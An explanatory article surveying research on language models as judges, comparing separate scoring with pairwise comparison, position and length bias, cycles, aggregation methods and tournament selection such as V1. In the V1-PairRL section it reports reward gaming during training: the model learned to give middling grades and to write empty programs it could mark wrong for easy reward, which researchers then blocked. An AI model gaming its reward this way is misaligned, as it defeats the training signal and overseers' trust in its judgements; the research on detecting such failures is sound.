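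A correction that shifts a judge's grades up or down may also fail on new material. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, raising all of one judge's grades by one level would have increased its exact agreement with people from 18.3 to 76.7 per cent on one set of conversations, but reduced it from 61.1 to 43.1 per cent on another.

### Getting more from separate scores

One of the easiest fixes is to use the judge's average grade instead of its most likely one, as the reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* does. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 60 per cent chance of a 4 and a 40 per cent chance of a 5, and gives answer B a 90 per cent chance of a 4 and a 10 per cent chance of a 5. The most likely grade is 4 for both, but the average is 4.4 for A and 4.1 for B. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies the information lost by keeping only the most likely grade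 as a main reason a judge's scores can disagree with its comparisons.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that the average of a model's grade distribution was more accurate than its most likely grade in 92 of 120 tests. When models scored single answers on RewardBench, using the average raised accuracy from 84.0 to 88.0 per cent for GPT-4o and from 72.2 to 79.3 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4o's most likely grades were tied for 17 per cent of pairs, and in 72 per cent of those ties the right answer had the higher average grade.

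For GPT-4o, a finer scale reduced ties only when the researchers used the average grade instead of the most likely one. When they increased the number of grades from 9 to 99, ties fell from 16 to 3 per cent with the average grade, rounded to a whole number, but rose to 20 per cent with the most likely grade.

Girrbach and colleagues tested two other ways to get a continuous score. The first is to ask the judge whether the answer is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score. Like averaging over grades, this matched or beat ordinary ratings at choosing between answers, raising average accuracy by up to 5 points. It was much less useful for predicting human grades, because the probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1. The second is to train a small classifier, or *probe*, on the judge's internal activations. Probes worked even for some judges whose output probabilities were unreliable,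 but they need training data and access to the model's internals.

Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first can make the scores worse. After writing an explanation, a model usually assigns more of the probability to one grade, so the probabilities contain less information. When the same Llama model was scored using the average grade, its RewardBench accuracy was 79.3 per cent without reasoning and 72.7 per cent with it.

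If the developer can't see the probabilities, they can average repeated scores instead. Landesberg averaged five scores per answer on 500 prompts, which reduced ties for first place from 99 to 29 per cent but improved accuracy only from 48.4 to 51.4 per cent. Rescoring only the top two answers, and only when the first scores were close, kept most of that gain and took about 8 calls per prompt instead of 20. In the paper-review study, averaging five ratings raised the rank correlation from 0.40 to 0.48, compared with 0.41 for Elo at the same number of calls. Nearly all the weak papers still passed, because the judge scored them too high every time.

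Graded examples need to cover the scale. Huang and Zhou also showed the model three similar papers with their reviewers' scores, and the rank correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.37. They think it fell mainly because the example papers had mostly middling scores and none above 8. The students who judged exam results had a similar problem when they knew only the average.

Telling the judge what earns the top score also helps. On a set of mathematics problems, 64.8 per cent of converted scores differed by more than ten points when the judge used a range of 6.2 to 7.2 instead of 0 to 5. This fell to 3.2 per cent when Kim and colleagues told the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer. On Arena-Hard, where quality is more a matter of opinion, the share fell only from 97.1 to 71.6 per cent.

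The best scoring range depends on the purpose. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared the scores people and models gave the same items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, and found the closest agreement on the 0-to-5 scale. Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so the shorter range didn't force ties. If raters can use only whole numbers, a 0-to-5 scale may match human grades well but be too coarse to pick the best of several good answers.

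With these fixes, separate scoring can beat direct comparison. In the RewardBench tests of averaged grades, it was more accurate for the three smaller judges. The Llama model, for example, reached 79.3 per cent when it scored each answer separately, 76.8 per cent when it graded both answers together and 74.2 per cent when it named a winner. GPT-4o was more accurate when it compared the answers in both orders, reaching 90.5 per cent, against 88.0 per cent when it scored them separately.

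## Errors that appear when a model sees both answers

GPT-4o's comparisons on RewardBench were run in both orders to guard against *position bias*, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. A judge that scores each answer alone can't have this bias, because its prompt contains only one answer.

### The swap test

A *swap test* gives the judge the same pair twice, in opposite orders. Suppose the judge reads A and then B, and picks A. It should pick A again when B comes first. If it picks the first answer again, it has now chosen B, and one of the two verdicts must be wrong unless the answers are equally good.

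Judging each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, gives an upper bound on a judge's accuracy without any human labels. A judge that changes its choice in 30 per cent of pairs must be wrong in at least 15 per cent of its verdicts, because one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs is wrong. A judge that never changes its choice can still be wrong, since it may prefer the worse answer in both orders.

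*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found strong position bias in every judge it tested, usually towards the first answer. Newer judges differ widely. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) showed 21 judges the answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50 per cent. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in the 2026 language models it tested, but found it in all eight "typed decision models", which are cheaper and faster.

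The direction of the bias varies too. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons of summaries in which order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict. The model picked whichever summary came second in both orders in 794 of them, and whichever came first in one. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) reports that the direction depends on the task. When order changed GPT-5.4-mini's choice, the model favoured the first text 97 per cent of the time when judging readability, but 3 per cent of the time when judging student essays. A developer therefore can't measure the bias on one task and apply the same correction to another.

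The usual remedy is to average over both orders. If *p*₁ is the probability that the judge prefers A when A comes first, and *p*₂ is the probability when A comes second, the corrected probability is

(*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2.

Suppose A's true lead is *d* on the log-odds scale and the answer shown first gets a fixed bonus *h*. The judge then prefers A with probability *p*₁ = σ(*d* + *h*) when A comes first and *p*₂ = σ(*d* − *h*) when it comes second. The average of the two is above one half exactly when *d* is positive. With *d* = 0.5 and *h* = 2, *p*₁ is 0.92 and *p*₂ is 0.18. The judge favours the first answer both times, but the average is 0.55, so A correctly wins.

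Averaging doubles the number of model calls. It also works less well if the developer has only the verdicts, not the probabilities, because the judge in this example would produce a tie by giving each answer one win. Choosing the order at random needs only one call per pair. Over many comparisons, this stops position from favouring one chatbot, but each verdict is still biased.

### Attractive features that don't matter

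Averaging the two orders can't remove a preference for long or confident answers, because an answer keeps those features in either position. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether such features affect direct comparison more than separate scoring. They used four open models as judges and combined both orders of every comparison, so position bias can't explain their results.

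The first test used 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules that software could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all the rules, then rewrote it to be more assertive, wordy or flattering without breaking any. The judges were told to assess only the formatting, so the right verdict was always a tie. Separate scores were tied in 85 to 93 per cent of cases, while direct comparison produced a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent.

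The second test used MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with answers from six chatbots. The researchers recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, then had another model, o3-mini, rewrite the losing answer in one of the three styles. They instructed o3-mini to keep the facts and numbers, including any mistakes. They counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten answer. The table gives the average over the three styles.

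| Judge | Flips, separate scoring | Flips, direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

The overall rates were about 9 per cent for separate scoring and 35 per cent for direct comparison. All three styles had nearly the same effect, and the larger models were no more resistant than the smaller ones.

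Not all of these flips are errors, since MT-Bench answers are open-ended and a stronger model's rewrite may be a real improvement. A low flip rate can also mean that a judge fails to distinguish between answers, since a judge that gives every answer a 7 never changes its preference.

A third test deals with both problems. The researchers reused the formatting prompts to compare an answer that followed all three rules with one that broke one, two or three. Without any change in style, both methods usually ranked the better answer higher. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, direct comparison became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules. The accuracy of separate scoring barely changed, so its stability in this test did not come from ignoring quality.

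Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots on a leaderboard more assertive and recalculated the rankings. These chatbots rose sharply in the ranking based on direct comparison, while the ranking based on separate scores changed less.

### Analysing each answer before comparing

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) also argue that comparison strengthens judges' preference for length and an authoritative tone. They used 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial, a dataset in which one answer follows the instruction and the other only looks better. One instruction asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The correct answer describes a robotic vacuum cleaner, and the other lists many uses of AI. When GPT-3.5 compared them directly, it chose the list because it was more comprehensive.

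The judges often identified the worse answer's weaknesses but gave them too little weight and chose it anyway. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described those weaknesses.

Their remedy, called PRePair, has the judge write an analysis of each answer alone. The judge then receives both answers and both analyses in a final prompt and picks the better answer. The table shows how often judges using PRePair and the two standard methods agreed with people on the adversarial pairs and on MT-Bench, where the answers are ordinary chatbot output.

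| Judge | Adversarial: separate | Adversarial: direct | Adversarial: PRePair | MT-Bench: separate | MT-Bench: direct | MT-Bench: PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

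Separate scoring did better on the adversarial pairs but worse on ordinary answers. Part of the gap on MT-Bench may come from frequent ties between whole-number scores. But direct comparison also did better on 358 ordinary chat pairs from RewardBench, where the researchers used each judge's average grade. GPT-4o's accuracy there was 93.9 per cent with direct comparison and 90.2 per cent with separate scores.

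The adversarial dataset doesn't isolate length or tone, so these results show only a general bias toward answers that look good. The bias was much smaller in the strongest judge. Direct comparison lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the adversarial pairs by 16 percentage points, but lowered GPT-4o's by only 2.

Analysing each answer separately helped the weaker judges. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the same kind of analysis with both answers in the prompt, it scored only 37.6 per cent on the adversarial pairs. GPT-4o scored 86.2 per cent either way.

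PRePair takes three calls for a single pair, but a developer can reuse each answer's analysis across pairs. Comparing every pair among 10 answers takes 10 analyses and 45 comparisons, or 55 calls instead of the 45 needed without the analyses.

In a larger study, *REIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the benefit depends on the model and the data. They tried 15 ways of prompting a judge with 25 open models on four datasets. PRePair had the highest average accuracy, at 67.9 per cent, compared with 66.2 per cent for simply asking which answer is better. Nearly all of the gain came from the adversarial pairs, where accuracy rose from 53.5 to 61.8 per cent. On InstruSum, which tests summaries written to detailed requirements, accuracy fell from 66.0 to 63.8 per cent.

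PRePair was most useful for weak models. When Liu and colleagues gave each method the model that suited it best, PRePair came seventh, with 85.8 per cent. The leading method, with 86.9 per cent, had the judge first write its own criteria and a reference answer. All 15 methods end in a direct comparison, so the study can't show whether separate scoring would have done better.

More elaborate comparisons sometimes made the weakness worse. One method had the judge compare the answers on several qualities, such as accuracy and fluency, in separate steps. It was the most accurate of the 15 methods on two datasets of ordinary answers, but scored only 42.3 per cent on the adversarial pairs.

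### Verdicts that change from run to run

A judge can also change its verdict when it compares the same two answers again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models each compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. The flip rate, the share of verdicts that differed from the most common one, averaged 13.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. Most questions had low rates, but for each judge 8 of the 29 were above 20 per cent. The order of the answers was random in each run, so position bias may explain some of the flips.

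At temperature 0, where a model chooses its most likely next word, the rates fell to 2.8 and 7.9 per cent. They didn't reach zero because cloud services can introduce small numerical differences between runs.

Yagubyan gives no flip rate for separate scores, but reports that repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a ten-point scale. The average gap between two answers was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If every pair had a gap of that size and scores could take any value, scoring each answer once would put the two in the wrong order 34 to 41 per cent of the time. With whole-number scores, many of these reversals would be ties instead.

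Yagubyan takes the small gaps as a sign that direct comparison creates differences that aren't there. The scores may also have been too coarse to show real differences, since both sets of answers averaged above 9 out of 10. A judge can be right to clearly prefer one of two answers with tied scores, as Landesberg's test of GPT-5 showed.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested four newer judges at temperature 0, running each benchmark ten times. The table shows how often two runs disagreed about which model did better on a question.

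| Judge | Direct comparison, Arena-Hard | Direct comparison, AlpacaEval 2 | Separate scores, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | – | 14.7% |

The benchmarks use different questions and pair the models differently, so the columns aren't cleanly comparable, but they show no sign that separate scoring is more repeatable. The choice of judge affected repeatability much more. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most repeatable of the four, although *BayesJudge* found a strong position bias in it.

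Most of these changes cancelled out over hundreds of questions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the same models were in the top three and the top five in all ten runs. With the two Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

### Cycles in judges' verdicts

A model that compares answers in pairs can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that can't occur when each answer has its own score. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models compare three chatbots' answers to each of a set of instructions, averaging over both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive for 4.0 per cent of instructions when the chatbots differed clearly in quality, and for 8.5 per cent when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were non-transitive for 21 to 23 per cent, close to the rate for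 random choices, regardless of how much the chatbots differed in quality.

Position bias caused some of the cycles. Averaging preferences over both orders, instead of using a random order, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17 to 44 per cent. It didn't help GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose averaged preferences were mostly close to 50 per cent. GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles in which every verdict stayed the same when the answers were swapped, so order can't be the only cause. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs, as in Tversky's model. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

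The researchers found no cycles among 20 chatbots when they averaged over all the instructions, but the win rates still didn't fit a single set of scores. When they ranked the chatbots by win rate against one anchor, using each of the 20 as the anchor in turn, only a fifth kept the same place in every ranking.

When a judge ranks more than two answers together, replacing one can also reverse the order of the others. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rank three answers, then replaced one of them. The order of the other two reversed in 7.1 per cent of cases when the replaced answer came last in the prompt, and in 13.5 per cent when it came first.

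### Weighting judges by reliability

A developer with several judges can use their contradictions to decide how much to trust each one. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, do this with a version of the Bradley–Terry model called BT-σ. It gives each judge *k* a noise level *n*ₖ, so that the chance of the judge preferring a to b is

σ((*s*(a) − *s*(b)) / *n*ₖ).

If answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B, a judge with a noise level of 1 prefers A with probability 0.88, and a judge with a noise level of 4 prefers it with probability 0.62. The developer fits the scores and noise levels together, using only the judges' comparisons. A judge that often contradicts itself can't match any single ranking well, so the fit gives it a high noise level and its preferences count for less.

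Qian and colleagues tested BT-σ with eight small open models that compared summaries of news articles. The noise levels closely tracked how often each judge produced cycles, and less closely how well it agreed with people. The average rank correlation with human scores was 0.505, compared with 0.494 when every judge had equal weight. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504 alone. The panel's main advantage was therefore that the developer didn't need human labels to find the best judge.

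*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) likewise found that a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge. Its judges tended to disagree with people on the same comparisons, and voting can't correct an error that most of the judges share.

### Whether inconsistency harms the ranking

Brocai and Becker argue that researchers worry too much about inconsistency, because most of it occurs when the two options are nearly equal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an option that leads by 0.1 should win only 52 per cent of the time, so a judge can be expected to reverse its choice on such a pair. With a lead of 3, the option should win 95 per cent of the time, so a loss is strong evidence of a mistake.

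The fitting process treats the two cases very differently. Reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by

log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ) = Δ,

where Δ is the gap between the scores. A reversal therefore counts 30 times as much at a gap of 3 as at a gap of 0.1. An ordinary consistency rate counts both reversals equally.

Brocai and Becker first checked this with simulated judges that all agreed with people on 60 per cent of pairs. Judges whose errors fell more often on pairs that were far apart produced worse final rankings.

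They then had six small models compare 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, presenting every pair in both orders. The table gives the readability results for four of the models. The middle columns show how often a model made the same choice in both orders, and the last column shows the rank correlation with teachers' judgments.

| Judge | Same choice, all pairs | Same choice, closest quarter | Same choice, farthest quarter | Rank correlation |
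|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

Gemma 3 4B gave contradictory verdicts on most pairs, yet it ranked the texts about as well as GPT-5.4-nano. Across both sets of texts, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the farthest pairs, but only 0.25 with consistency on the closest pairs. Both correlations come from just 12 combinations of judge and dataset. No judge produced a full cycle. The violations of transitivity came mainly from ties, as when a judge rated A equal to B and B equal to C but preferred A to C.

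This is a good reason not to reject a judge for a low consistency rate alone. It applies less well to best-of-n selection, where one model often produces several similar answers and the choice depends on close pairs. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and as leaderboards compare models of nearly equal ability.

The reply also doesn't cover a consistent bias towards something irrelevant. Suppose A is better than B by 0.5, but B is longer and the judge's bias towards length adds 1.0 in B's favour. The judge will prefer B 62 per cent of the time. If the developer repeats the comparison 101 times and takes a majority vote, B will win about 99 per cent of the time, because repetition reduces random noise but leaves the bias in place.

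Consistency tests can't detect this bias either. Let *q* be an answer's quality, ℓ its length and β the value the judge places on length. The judge's log-odds of preferring a to b are

*q*(a) − *q*(b) + β(ℓ(a) − ℓ(b)) = (*q*(a) + βℓ(a)) − (*q*(b) + βℓ(b)).

This is an ordinary Bradley–Terry model in which each score is *q* + βℓ. Apart from random noise, a judge that fits this model passes every swap test and never produces a cycle, and BT-σ would treat it as reliable. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their method might not remove a preference for length shared by most of the judges. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) makes the general point that comparisons alone can't separate quality from a judge's preferences about presentation.

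The effect of answer length still depends on the judge. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested 15 judges and found a strong preference for longer answers in cheap models and none in the most capable ones. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that wordiness still influenced the 2026 language models it tested, more than it influenced typed decision models. A developer can check a judge by padding an answer without changing its content and seeing whether the verdict changes, or by comparing its verdicts with a small set of trusted labels.

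## From comparisons to a choice among many, and the cost

A developer who uses pairwise comparison to find the best of 16 answers has to combine many verdicts into one choice, and some of those verdicts will be wrong. It also takes more calls. Scoring each answer separately takes 16, while comparing every pair of *n* answers takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which is 120 here, or 240 if the model judges each pair in both orders.

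Each comparison prompt also contains two answers instead of one, so the judge reads 480 answers over 240 calls, 30 times as many as in separate scoring.

### Ways to need fewer comparisons

Most developers skip some of the pairs. The table shows how many judgments several methods need for 16 answers, and what happens if the judge's only mistake is to rule against the best answer once.

| Method | Comparisons | Effect of one wrong verdict against the best answer |
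|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 120 | It ties with the second-best answer, or falls behind if that was the answer it lost to |
| Merge sort | At most 49 | It can drop several places |
| Swiss pairing, four rounds | 32 | It loses first place |
| Double elimination | 30 or 31 | It can still win, but a second loss eliminates it |
| Fixed opponent | 16 | It joins the answers that lost to the opponent |
| Knockout | 15 | It is out |

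In a *knockout*, the winner of each match goes on to the next round. The best of 16 answers must win four matches in a row. If each verdict is right 90 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it wins all four 66 per cent of the time.

*Merge sort* builds short sorted lists and merges them by repeatedly comparing the answers at the top of each. Suppose a weak answer wrongly beats the best one and goes directly above it. In the next merge, every answer from the other list that beats the weak one moves ahead of both, because the best answer isn't compared until the weak one has been placed.

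*Swiss pairing*, another method from chess, compares every answer in every round with one that has a similar record. With 16 answers and no draws, exactly one is unbeaten after four rounds, so an answer that has lost once cannot finish first, as in a knockout, unless there are further rounds. Swiss pairing makes more comparisons than a knockout, which helps to rank the lower places.

If each answer is compared with the same *fixed opponent*, or anchor, a wrong verdict affects only one answer. But if the judge names only the winner of each comparison, the answers are sorted into just two groups, those that beat the anchor and those that lost to it, and there is no way to choose within the better group.

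A developer can also compare a selection of pairs and fit Bradley–Terry scores to the incomplete table. Other results can outweigh a wrong verdict, provided each answer has enough of them. Elo does something similar one match at a time:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − predicted chance of winning),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If *K* is 32, a player with an even chance gains 16 points by winning, and a player with a 90 per cent chance drops about 29 points by losing. Later matches gradually correct a mistake, so an error near the end does more damage than one near the start. For a fixed set of verdicts, fitting all the scores together removes this dependence on order.

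Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use a *pivot tournament*, which concentrates on the leading candidates. It first arranges the candidates in a random circle and compares neighbours. Every candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, so position bias tends to cancel. The *k* candidates that do best become pivots, and every other candidate then plays each pivot. The total number of comparisons is

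*n* + *k*(*n* − *k*) + *k*(*k* − 1)/2,

or 45 for 16 candidates and two pivots. The candidate with the highest average chance of winning is the final choice. A wrong verdict in the circle can stop the best candidate from becoming a pivot. It then plays mostly against strong opponents, while the pivots play everyone, which makes its average harder to compare with theirs.

Joint scoring avoids the problem by judging the whole list in one call. The benchmark in *RewardAnything* contains 1,002 ranked lists, equivalent to 31,806 pairs, and its developers considered pairwise judging too expensive to run on it. Whole lists also helped in training, where replacing them with pairs lowered the developers' model's accuracy from 81.9 to 73.2 per cent.

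### Shortlists in search

Search engineers faced the same problem earlier, with far more candidates. In 2019 Rodrigo Nogueira and colleagues described a system with three stages. A keyword search retrieved passages, a model called monoBERT scored each passage alone against the query, and a second model, duoBERT, compared pairs of the top-scoring passages. A shortlist of 50 passages has 2,450 ordered pairs, while 1,000 passages have 999,000. But if monoBERT leaves a good passage off the shortlist, duoBERT never compares it.

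In 2023 Zhen Qin and colleagues at Google replaced the trained comparator with a prompted language model, a method they called *pairwise ranking prompting*. One version starts at the bottom of the list, compares neighbours and swaps them if the lower one is better. A single pass takes *n* − 1 comparisons and moves the best passage to the top if every verdict is right. A wrong verdict against that passage leaves it partway up, but the next pass can move it higher.

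Newer systems put several passages in one prompt. Anton Korikov and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge passages in batches and repeated the judgements. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) cites this among the evidence that joint, repeated scoring can improve both quality and efficiency.

### V1: a tournament for a model's own solutions

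*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies tournaments to programming and mathematics. A model writes several solutions to a problem, then judges them itself without running any code. It reads two solutions together and grades each for correctness from 1 to 10, and the solution with the higher grade wins.

The algorithm, published in March 2026, has two phases. The first compares every solution with at least two others. It begins with random pairs, then matches solutions that still need comparisons with others that have similar results so far. The second phase uses the remaining comparisons on close contests. It sorts the solutions by their current results and pairs neighbours, preferring pairs that haven't been compared. With 16 solutions, the first phase needs at least 16 comparisons, so a budget of 16 leaves none for the second. Singh and colleagues also tested budgets of 32 and 48.

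The ranking uses a weighted win rate. If the judge grades two solutions *r*₁ and *r*₂, the comparison has weight

*w* = max(|*r*₁ − *r*₂|/9, 0.1).

A solution's weighted win rate is the total weight of its wins plus half the weight of its ties, all divided by the total weight of its comparisons. Suppose a solution beats one opponent by 9 to 3 and loses to another by 7 to 8. The weights are 0.67 and 0.11, so its weighted win rate is 0.86 instead of an unweighted 0.5. Weighting reduces the effect of a wrong judgment when the two scores are close, but increases it when they are far apart. If the solution had won two comparisons by one point each and wrongly lost a third by 2 to 9, its weighted win rate would be only 0.22.

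GPT-OSS-20B solved 73.3 per cent of the 165 CodeContests problems when it used a tournament to choose among 16 solutions to each problem, and 66.1 per cent when it scored each solution alone, a difference of 12 problems. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, the tournament helped most with the hard ones. A single attempt solved 40.2 per cent of these, and choosing among 16 attempts with 48 comparisons solved 63.9 per cent.

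Singh and colleagues also tested repairs on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 reported bugs in real software. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each bug and judged them from the bug report and the patches alone. The tournament's choice fixed 33.3 per cent of the bugs, compared with 28.3 per cent for separate scoring and 26.3 per cent for always taking the first patch.

These tests gave both methods the same number of solutions, but the tournament could use up to three times as many judging calls. A fairer test gave each method a total of 64 calls for writing and judging. The tournament used 16 calls to write solutions and 48 to compare them, while separate scoring used 32 to write solutions and 32 to score each one once. Qwen3-4B averaged about 45 per cent on the programming benchmarks with the tournament and 33 per cent with separate scoring.

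Even this test doesn't equalise compute, because a comparison prompt is longer than a scoring prompt. It also includes only one use of the extra calls in separate scoring, which is to score 16 more solutions. Those are of little use if the judge can't tell good solutions from bad ones. The developer could instead have written 16 solutions and scored each three times.

### Twelve solutions with full marks

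One LiveCodeBench problem shows how separate scores can fail. The task is to assign numbers to groups by divisibility, and four of Qwen3-4B's 16 solutions were correct. When the model scored each solution alone, it gave 12 of them 10 out of 10. Nine of those were wrong, and it gave one of the correct solutions only 3.

A random pick from the 12 top-scoring solutions would be right a quarter of the time, as often as a random pick from all 16, so the scores did not improve the choice. Singh and colleagues broke ties by taking the earliest solution, which here checked every number against every group and was too slow for large inputs. The tournament chose a correct solution that searched only for divisors. Both programs give the right answer on small examples, so the difference in speed is easier to notice side by side.

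On another problem, separate scoring gave all 16 solutions 10 out of 10, although only the first was correct. It chose that solution only because of the tie-breaking rule, while the tournament ranked it last. Singh and colleagues suggest that when solutions look alike, comparison can turn small differences in style into a ranking. In one of the software repairs, the tournament ranked a more elaborate patch that changed two files and introduced new faults above a short patch that worked.

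The separate scorer in these tests gave each solution one whole-number grade, without the averaging that can break ties. Part of the tournament's advantage may therefore come from comparing it with a weak version of separate scoring.

### Training one model to solve and compare

Singh and colleagues also trained a model to both write solutions and compare them, in a method called V1-PairRL. At each step, Qwen3-4B writes four solutions to a programming problem and gets a reward of 1 for each solution that passes every test and 0 otherwise. It then grades pairs of its own solutions and gets a second reward if its grades match the test results. Because the pairs always come from the current version of the model, the comparison training keeps up as the solutions improve.

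The researchers had to prevent two kinds of collapse. In the first, the model learned to give every solution a middling grade. Let *v* be the grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let *y* be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. If the reward is 1 − |*v* − *y*|, a grade of 0.5 always earns 0.5, whether or not the solution is correct. The researchers therefore gave no reward unless the grade was within 0.2 of *y*, so only grades near 0 or 1 could earn anything.

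The second collapse arose because the same model wrote the programs and judged them. It could earn the full judging reward by writing two empty programs and marking both wrong, since an empty program is easy to recognise as wrong. To stop this, Singh and colleagues trained the judge only on pairs with at least one correct solution.

They compared V1-PairRL with a model trained only to write solutions. That model was trained on eight solutions per problem, while V1-PairRL was trained on four solutions and four judgements. When both models chose among 16 solutions using the same tournament, V1-PairRL scored 3.6 percentage points higher on one version of LiveCodeBench. It also wrote better solutions, leading by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 on CodeContests without any selection.

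A third model's judge was trained to score one solution at a time. V1-PairRL beat that model by 6.5 to 7.3 points when each used its own method to choose among 16 solutions, but V1-PairRL made 32 comparisons, while the other model gave 16 scores.

### Comparing one aspect at a time

A judge that names an overall winner has to weigh every quality at once. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) divides the work among five prompts. For a mathematics problem, for example, one prompt asks which solution has fewer mistakes and another asks which handles edge cases better. Each prompt is run with the two solutions in both orders. The solution with more votes wins the match, and a knockout tournament of these matches selects one solution from eight.

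Guan and Du compared this with two simpler methods. In one, the judge uses the same aspects but approves or rejects each solution on its own. The other is a knockout in which the judge answers one general question, "which solution is better?", five times per match. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions and the smaller GPT-5-mini judged them. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, Humanity's Last Exam is a set of hard academic questions, and the chess task is to complete a legal move.

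| Method | AIME | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate approvals, five aspects | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 | 62.0 |
| Knockout, general question | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 | 61.7 |
| Knockout, five aspects | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 | 70.0 |

The combination worked best, but the general knockout, which used comparison alone, was less accurate than separate approvals on all four tasks. The same was true when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the solutions and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged them. A developer who already scores answers separately might therefore gain more from better questions than from a tournament.

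The aspects also let a user change which solutions win. When Guan and Du added a prompt that favoured brevity and gave it three votes, the chosen AIME solutions became 13 to 16 per cent shorter, and accuracy fell by at most three problems.

The knockout takes more computation than separate approvals. It has seven matches, each judged on five aspects in two orders, so the judge makes 70 calls and reads 140 solutions. Separate approvals take 40 calls and read 40 solutions. With more candidates, the ratio of solutions read approaches four to one. The knockout is also slower, because each round must wait for the previous one, while all the approvals can run at once. Guan and Du did not test whether separate approvals would perform as well as the knockout if they could use the same amount of text.

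For the chess task, they also tried other ways of organising the matches:

| Format | Matches for eight solutions | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 70.0% |
| Swiss, three rounds | 12 | 70.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 72.3% |
| Every pair | 28 | 75.7% |

At least one of the eight solutions was correct for 80 per cent of the problems, so no method of choosing among them could score higher than that. Guan and Du prefer the knockout because the other tournaments gained little. The Swiss result is unsurprising, since three rounds among eight solutions leave one unbeaten winner, as a knockout does. But the knockout scored 10 points below the maximum, and comparing every pair closed more than half of that gap. Whether this is worth four times as many comparisons depends on the value of a correct answer.

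### Comparing methods at equal cost

A larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain a correct answer, but it also gives the judge more chances to choose a wrong one. When Buvanesh and colleagues used V1 to choose among GPT-OSS-20B's LiveCodeBench solutions, increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 128 improved the final choice only modestly. The gap between V1's accuracy and the share of problems with at least one correct solution widened from about 5 to 11 points. A developer should therefore compare methods by what they achieve for the total money spent on writing and judging solutions.

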